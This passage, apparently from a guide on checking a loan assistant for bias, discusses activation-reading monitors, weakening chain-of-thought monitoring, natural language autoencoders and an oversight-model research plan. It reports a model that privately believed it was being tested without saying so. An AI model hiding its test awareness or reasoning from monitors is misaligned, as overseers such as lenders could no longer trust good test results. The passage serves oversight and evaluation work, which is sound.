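All these tests examine what the assistant does on selected cases. A monitor that reads its activations could, in principle, look for improper influences on every application. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

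Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so a lender shouldn't accept an update on their evidence alone.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to make such translations. One model turns a set of activations into a short description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that carry information about the activations. It doesn't directly reward truth or readability, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

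Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. That would be useful to a lender, because a good result in a paired test is less convincing if the assistant recognised the test. The descriptions can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. They might show that a loan assistant has inferred an applicant's religion, but they wouldn't show whether the inference changed the decision.

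The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. A lender could measure those limits for its own assistant by planting known biases in test copies and counting how many the monitor finds.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a more ambitious tool, a separate model trained on many experiments with the model it oversees. Among other things, the tool should be able to determine whether a model treats users differently after inferring something about their identity. It would turn that question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets the criterion. This is a research plan from July 2026, with no results yet. If it succeeds, the tool could find features that nobody had thought to list and write the paired cases for them, which is the most laborious part of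 the acceptance test.
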